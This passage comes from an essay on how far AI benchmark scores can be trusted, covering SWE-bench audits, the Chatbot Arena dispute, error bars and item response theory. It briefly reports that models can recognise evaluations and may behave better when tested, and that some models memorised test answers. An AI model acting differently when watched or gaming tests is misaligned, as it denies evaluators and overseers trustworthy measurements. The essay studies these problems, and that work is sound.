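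They borrowed from *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics engineers use to decide how high to build a sea wall against floods larger than any on record. They transformed each probability *p* into −log(−log *p*) and plotted it against the logarithm of the share of requests at least that risky. For the riskiest requests, the points lie close to a straight line, which can be extended beyond the data. Suppose the worst of 100 requests has a one-in-1,000,000,000 chance of producing the dangerous answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a one-in-1,000,000 chance. On a straight line, each tenfold increase in requests cuts the number of zeros in the odds by the same proportion, here a third. The worst of 10,000 requests would then have a one-in-10,000 chance, the worst of 100,000 about 0.2 per cent, and the worst of a million almost 2 per cent. A developer who ran each of the first 1,000 requests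 once would almost certainly have seen no dangerous answer.

Jones and colleagues made such forecasts for behaviours including giving instructions for dangerous chemicals and seeking power, and the forecasts held for up to 1,000 times as many requests as they had used to make them. Like all extrapolation from extremes, including the estimation of tail exponents in finance, the method depends on a few of the largest values, and the line may bend beyond them. It also assumes that future requests will resemble the test requests, but people trying to misuse a model look for new kinds of request and share the ones that work. The method can't forecast harms that nobody has thought of, because somebody has to name the dangerous behaviour first.

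Any of these estimates may also be too low if a model behaves better when it recognises a test, and adding more questions that it can recognise as tests would not correct this. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) found that leading models could distinguish test conversations from real ones much better than chance, though not as well as people could.

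### Hardt's defence of rankings

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist, accepts nearly all of these criticisms and still defends benchmarks. In his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, he calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". Statisticians recommend keeping test data locked away, but machine-learning researchers put theirs on the internet and competed on the same questions for years. The field made enormous progress this way, even though the practice should have produced models that were good only at those questions. Much of that progress came through ImageNet. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) recounts how a neural network's easy victory there in 2012 started the boom in deep learning.

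Hardt's explanation is that benchmarks can show which of two models is better even though they are bad at measuring how good either one is. The best evidence comes from *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), for which Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new test photographs, following the original makers' procedure as closely as they could. If researchers had spent years tuning their models to the quirks of the old photographs, the most heavily tuned models should have dropped down the ranking. All the models lost accuracy, by 11 to 14 percentage points, but their order hardly changed. Each point gained on the old test corresponded to slightly more than a point on the new one. Engstrom and colleagues, in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), traced most of the lost accuracy to a subtle difference in how the two groups had selected their photographs.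 Even a careful copy of a test can thus be several points harder than the original, which supports Hardt's distrust of absolute scores.

Hardt adds that model rankings on ImageNet carry over to many other image datasets. Researchers built one, ImageNot, from noisy web material to be as unlike ImageNet as possible. When they trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order.

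That last experiment also shows why the defence is weaker for language models. The ImageNet researchers all trained on the same photographs, so a better result meant a better design. Companies train language models on different and mostly secret collections of text, so a worse model may score higher because its makers prepared it better for the test. Hardt proposes giving every model the same extra training on the task before comparing them. This makes the comparison fair, but it requires access that companies rarely give outsiders, and it ranks the models by how they perform after the extra training, not by how the versions sold to customers perform.

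Rankings that combine many tasks have a further problem, because adding a weak model can reverse the order of two stronger ones. Suppose model A beats model B on three tasks out of five and loses on two, and a leaderboard orders models by their average place. A leads with an average place of 1.4, against 1.6 for B. Then a weaker model C is added, which comes last on the three tasks that A wins and second, between B and A, on the other two. A's average place worsens to 1.8 while B's remains 1.6, so B takes the lead although neither model has changed. A leaderboard can avoid this by averaging raw scores, but then the tasks with the widest spread of scores count the most. Hardt reports that adding weak models reorders stronger ones on popular benchmarks, and he does not expect the old stability of rankings to return for tests that combine many tasks.

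The results of Desai and colleagues suggest that the defence holds for capabilities but fails for safety. Reasoning and knowledge tests ranked the 53 models similarly, so either ranking can help a buyer who wants a generally stronger model. The models came from many developers and ranged from very small to very large, which makes them easier to rank than two flagship products released a week apart. Two safety tests with the same label often gave unrelated rankings, so the models had no stable order on safety.

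A ranking is also enough only for some decisions, such as when a researcher is choosing between two designs or a customer has already decided to buy one of them. A hospital deciding whether to let a model advise on doses needs to know how often and how badly it will be wrong. Even the best model might be unfit for that, just as all six of Epoch's candidates were unfit for Epoch's own work.

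## How has AI evaluation responded so far?

Many people use benchmark scores for decisions that need more than a ranking. Developers include scores in their model launch posts, and the trade press repeats them. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a survey of 100 chief information officers, which found that external benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model. Some investors have also funded Arena, the company behind the best-known leaderboard, which raised $150 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $1.7 billion. According to The Next Web (2026), it had become a $100 million business by June.

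Safety policies use scores too. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts models by how dangerous they could be, and in 2024 the company used a coding benchmark, among several other tests, to track whether a model had reached "medium" risk for acting on its own. Since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their makers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

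If everyone discounted the scores, developers would lose the evidence of progress that is easiest to get. Buyers would have to try models on their own work, as Epoch AI did, and repeat this with each release. Investors would lose a common measure, and those who invested in Arena would own a company with much less to sell. Safety teams and regulators would have a harder problem, because they can't apply a threshold without some kind of measurement. The Commission would struggle to restrict a model based on a test if the developer could demonstrate the test's faults in court.

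The harm from a wrong score also depends on the direction of the error. A buyer who trusts an inflated score wastes money, but a safety team that trusts too low a score may release a model without the safeguards it needs.

### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, gives a model a real bug report from one of 12 open-source projects and the project's code from before the bug was fixed. The model changes the code without seeing the tests used to grade it. The new code must pass tests that failed before the human fix, as well as tests that already passed, which check that the model has not broken anything else.

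The tests caused trouble because programmers had written them to check one particular fix. In one task, a function ignored a setting that users could supply. To pass, a model had to guess that the project's maintainers had decided to retire the setting, and then reproduce the exact wording of a warning they had agreed on in a discussion the model could not see.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an attempt to remove such tasks. Working with the benchmark's creators, OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 tasks. Three people reviewed each task, and it was discarded if any of them found a serious fault, which removed 68.3 per cent. In August 2024 OpenAI published 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified, along with all the reviewers' labels. Its GPT-4o model scored 33.2 per cent on the new set, up from 16 per cent on the original. The new set had a larger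 share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the original benchmark had probably understated the model's ability. OpenAI warned at the time that models trained on internet text had probably seen the tasks, since the bug reports and fixes were public.

By February 2026 the best score was 80.9 per cent, only six points higher than six months earlier. To find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the test, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of the tasks, or 59.4 per cent. About a third of the 138 had tests that required some unstated detail, such as a particular function name, and almost a fifth had tests for features missing from the task description. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16 per cent of the whole benchmark,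 so a model that had never seen the answers would have struggled to score much above 84 per cent.

OpenAI found strong evidence that the models' training data included some of the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the task did not explicitly ask for, and GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the project had added a setting of that name around version 4.1. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced fixes or task descriptions for some tasks, often word for word. OpenAI did not say how many tasks were affected for each model, so nobody can correct the scores. Discounting GPT-5.2's 31 suspicious successes would lower its score by about six points.

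OpenAI wrote on 23 February 2026, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, that gains on the benchmark "no longer reflect meaningful improvements in models' real-world software development abilities". It stopped reporting scores on it and asked other developers to do the same. OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, a harder set from Scale AI with 731 public tasks in several programming languages. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, also moved its public dashboard to SWE-bench Pro (*Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*).

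The next day, an outsider objected in a LessWrong post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, which reported an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks and urged readers not to switch to the benchmark. Many of the tests barely checked the feature the model was supposed to build. One preserved an old bug. A correct program should have returned "true" when checking whether the number 3 was absent from a list that didn't contain it, but the test accepted only "false". The author had relied on Claude for the analysis, so individual findings needed checking, but the overall conclusion held up.

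OpenAI reached a similar conclusion five months later. By then the best models' pass rate on the public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automatic filter that flagged 286 of the 731 tasks, which then went through two reviews. Teams of five engineers judged 249 of the flagged tasks to be broken, and AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 to be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of all the tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation. The true share may be higher, since nobody reviewed the tasks that the filter did not flag.

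The top score is hard to interpret. If 30 per cent of the tasks were broken, about 512 were sound. A model that passed 80.3 per cent passed 587, so at least 75 of its passes came on broken tasks. It may have memorised those answers, guessed the missing requirements, or made mistakes that the tests were too weak to catch, and the score does not distinguish between these.

### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

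Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023 and is now called simply Arena, has no fixed questions to leak. Visitors type whatever they like, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which resembles the Rasch model with an opponent in place of a question:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score)/400)).

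A model with a 100-point lead should win 64 per cent of votes, and one with a 17-point lead should win just over 52 per cent.

In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 did well on the leaderboard with a version that differed from the one people could download. Willison (2025) reposted the organisers' statement that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised this version to please human voters. Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that a company could test many variants privately, see all their scores and publish only the best. Records of about two million votes and a three-month sample of the site's traffic showed that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before the Llama 4 release. Google had tested ten, and academic laboratories none.

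Testing several variants and reporting only the best score inflates the result even if the variants are identical. With 1,000 votes against equally strong opponents, a model's score has a standard error of about 11 points, and the highest of 27 such scores will on average be about 22 points too high. With 3,000 votes each, the advantage falls to about 13 points. Singh and colleagues entered two copies of the same model, and one scored 1,052 while the other scored 1,069, with four other models in between.

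LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that the difference in scores was ordinary noise because the margins of error, roughly 20 points either way, overlapped. This is correct, but it does not answer the objection, because a company that enters many variants and shows the public only one is exploiting that noise.

The organisers had a better case on the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues gave a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one part of their paper and about 50 points from twenty in another. Both figures came from a simulation and depended on how much they assumed the variants differed. LMArena estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes came in. It added that if the variants really differ, a leaderboard is supposed to find the best one. That is fair if voters and customers want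 the same things, but Meta had just shown with Llama 4 that a company can tune a model for votes.

Private testing also gave companies more of the visitors' questions to learn from. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received less than a third. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's extra training from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and a language model as judge, so the experiment can't establish with certainty what would happen with human votes. But ArenaHard results closely track the Arena's rankings, so some benefit on the Arena is likely. Several of the critics worked at Cohere, which competes on the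 leaderboard, and they disclosed this.

They asked Arena for five changes. The most important were to publish every score, including those of private variants, and to limit how many variants a company can test at once, for example to three. Arena has since made some changes, according to its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. It now keeps a public list of retired models, which was one of the five requests. A company that wants a score listed before release must confirm in writing that the public will get the same model. If a model was tested privately, its score is preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

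Companies may still test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw the ones they don't like. Fresh votes eventually correct a lucky score, but they don't remove the advantage of the additional data companies get from these tests, and outsiders don't learn how many variants did badly. A stricter rule would also be commercially awkward for Arena, since its model evaluation customers include OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft, according to Roof and Drew in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*.

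### Error bars and paired comparisons

Other repairs are technical, and the simplest are decades old. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends publishing a standard error with each score and comparing models question by question. Suppose model A gets 400 of 500 questions right (80 per cent) and model B gets 385 (77 per cent). A 3-point gap could easily be luck if the models had taken different tests of this length, but they answered the same questions, so neither had an easier test.

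| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 370 | 30 |
| **A wrong** | 15 | 85 |

Only the 45 questions on which they differ help to decide which model is better. The squared standard error of the gap is

(share of questions on which they differ − gap²) / number of questions = (0.09 − 0.03²) / 500.

This gives a standard error of 1.3 points and a margin of error of 2.6. The true gap probably lies between 0.4 and 5.6 points, so A seems better.

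That conclusion holds only if the questions are independent. Suppose they come in 100 groups of five, with each group about one document. A model that misreads a document tends to get several of its questions wrong. If the differences between A and B have a correlation of 0.5 within a group, the variance is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 times as large, and the margin grows from 2.6 to 4.5 points, so the gap could be due to chance.

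Developers have been slow to adopt these methods. *evalci* (2026), which presents free software for such calculations, reported in July that researchers still mostly give scores without error bars, and that a correct standard error can be more than three times the naive one. The standard errors that testers do give are often wrong. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the usual ones are 40 to 60 per cent too small, which means the true ones are about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large.

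Error bars address only the complaint about noise. On SWE-bench Verified, they would have shown how precisely models' pass rates were measured, but not that the test was partly faulty and that models had partly memorised it.

### Models of ability

An average also treats every question alike, whereas item response theory estimates how each one behaves. The version Kearns uses adds two quantities to the Rasch model:

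chance of a correct answer = *c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + e^(−*a*(ability − difficulty))).

Here *c* is the chance of guessing correctly, and *a* measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. With five options *c* is 0.2, so a model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 60 per cent chance of getting it right. If *a* is negative, strong models fail the question more often than weak ones, and its answer key is probably wrong. Testers can drop such questions and keep the most informative ones, making the test shorter but almost as precise as the full version.

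This helps with faulty questions and some kinds of noise. It helps much less with contamination, because a question that every model has memorised looks like an easy one. It also doesn't establish what the "ability" is.

Kearns tried to address that last problem with a *structured capabilities model*. In it, an AI model's size, measured by its number of parameters (the values adjusted in training), affects several hidden capabilities, which in turn affect its test scores. Each test also has its own error. He fitted this to the results of 4,395 openly available models on 19 sets of multiple-choice questions. Ordinary factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden causes behind many correlated scores, had produced one dominant factor that explained 72 per cent of the variance the tests shared and tended to rise with size. Kearns's method produced three sizeable factors, which explained 41, 36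 and 14 per cent. They correspond roughly to simple parsing and counting, to inference and common sense, and to keeping track of many steps.

Kearns concludes that the single general ability was mostly a stand-in for model size, but his own results point to a different explanation. When he left size out but kept the S-shaped curve relating capability to score, he got nearly the same three factors, so they seem to come mostly from the curve. This leaves his analysis open to an objection much like Michell's complaint about the Rasch model.

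The model also predicted results on unseen tests with a smaller average error than its main rival, 1.16 against 1.47. But about 70 per cent of that improvement came from a single set of questions, and the difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.64). The method needs each model's parameter count, which the leading companies usually keep secret, and Kearns did not try it on safety tests. It is a serious attempt to address construct validity, but so far it gives buyers and regulators little they can use.

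### Publishing answers and hiding questions

All of these analyses need each model's answer to each question, but most testers discard those answers once they have the average. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) proposes that researchers routinely publish them. It also presents OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million answers from 444 models to over 160,000 questions. With such records, outsiders can find bad questions and check whether the questions in a benchmark measure the same thing, though someone must still fix any problems they find. Coverage is uneven, and some datasets in the archive have answers from only 11 models, too few for most item-response methods.

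OpenAI released all its reviewers' labels in 2024, but Ganhotra points out that it published none for either of its 2026 audits, so other researchers cannot drop the broken tasks and recalculate old scores. He proposes that leaderboards publish scores only with an audit trail, including a second score on any cleaner subset.

Publishing a test also makes it easier to train on, so some testers hide theirs. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Pigott (2026) had practising engineers write 100 new coding tasks and released only 24. He also tested the graders, a step that SWE-bench had shown to be necessary. Each grader must give the engineer's own solution full marks and the untouched code none, and for nearly half the tasks it must also correctly score lazy or deliberately deceptive solutions. Each model made five attempts at each task. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3 per cent and GPT-6 Astra 63.7 per cent, a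 gap that Pigott reported was not statistically significant.

His design addresses the complaints about contamination, noise and bad marking. But he chose the final tasks because they were hard for current models, and if he used some of the seven models he ranked to make that selection, the test may be unfair to them. Readers also cannot check the 76 hidden tasks, which are not entirely hidden, since testing a commercial model means sending the tasks to the company that runs it.

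Other testers regularly add new questions instead of keeping them secret. LiveCodeBench, for example, collects programming problems with their dates, so that a tester can use only those published after a model's training ended. Testing the next model requires newer problems, which makes scores from different periods hard to compare.

Keeping a benchmark secret is much less useful when the developer of the model being tested is the one who holds it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it reported a score of 73.1 per cent on an internal benchmark called Expert-SWE, but it didn't describe how it had built the benchmark or give results for other companies' models. Customers can't learn anything from such a test, even if OpenAI can.

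### Paid work

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on samples of real work, which avoids the question of what a test measures. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, using projects that freelancers had done for pay. Human judges compare the AI's result with the professional's and count it as a success if it is at least as good. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported success rates of 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

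This is the best answer so far to the complaint that scores don't predict useful work, because the test is much closer to the job. A client with similar projects can read the figure almost literally. The rise is also far too large to be explained by noise or a few bad projects.

Freelance projects come with a written brief and a finished product for comparison. Much other work, such as running a team or answering patients' questions over several months, has neither. The index also counts a slightly clumsy logo and a dangerously wrong engineering drawing as the same failure, so it doesn't address the problem of rare, serious errors. A safety team can't use a high score on paid work to judge whether a model would help someone build a weapon.

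### Is this domestication or absorption?

Benchmarks remain the default tool. Individual tests are replaced quickly, but launch posts in late 2026 still rely on a table of scores, usually without error bars. Even a discredited test can stay in use. Epoch AI labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" on its page for the benchmark, but still uses 484 of the 500 tasks in its own evaluations. The most significant change in the tables is the addition of tests such as the Remote Labor Index, which Anthropic included when it launched Fable 5.2.

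AI developers have narrowed their claims mostly in the small print. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it put an asterisk on the model's SWE-bench Pro score, saying that "labs have noted evidence of memorization". Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7 with a footnote about suspect test problems in three versions of SWE-bench. Both companies kept the scores in their announcements. Developers who sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI are expected to go further and make their safety evaluations internally valid, externally valid and reproducible, which covers most of what the critics want. It is too early to know how strictly the European Commission will interpret these requirements.

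The field has done best at re-examining old results. OpenAI paid engineers to look for faults in a benchmark it had helped create, and then in the one it had recommended, and published embarrassing findings both times. The physics audit that corrected six benchmarks is another example. But nobody has revisited the decisions that relied on the old scores. OpenAI wrote that flawed tests can misrepresent a model's safety, yet in neither of its 2026 statements did it report reassessing the risk levels it had assigned with the help of such tests.

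The main evidence that AI evaluation is absorbing the criticism is how quickly it has responded. Economists ignored Yule for almost fifty years, while OpenAI withdrew its own benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, 18 months after launching it. Newer tests also address earlier failures. Pigott's checks on his graders address the faults that OpenAI's engineers found, and the Remote Labor Index measures something close to what buyers want to know. If these designs become normal, the field will have changed its tool as much as brain-imaging researchers changed theirs.

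The case for domestication is that developers have treated each failure as the fault of one benchmark. OpenAI replaced one set of tasks taken from public code with another, and recommended the new set without an audit thorough enough to find what a forum user reported a day later. Arena accepted that private testing can distort scores but still kept it. The statistical repairs make scores more precise but don't establish what the scores measure. Better marking would not help the bias tests whose rankings follow reasoning ability, because the answers are already correct and the error is in calling them tests of bias.

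For now, domestication better describes the field as a whole. Coding is the exception, or may soon be one, probably because programmers can run the tests, read the code and see when a correct answer has failed, whereas nobody can check a "harmlessness" score that way.
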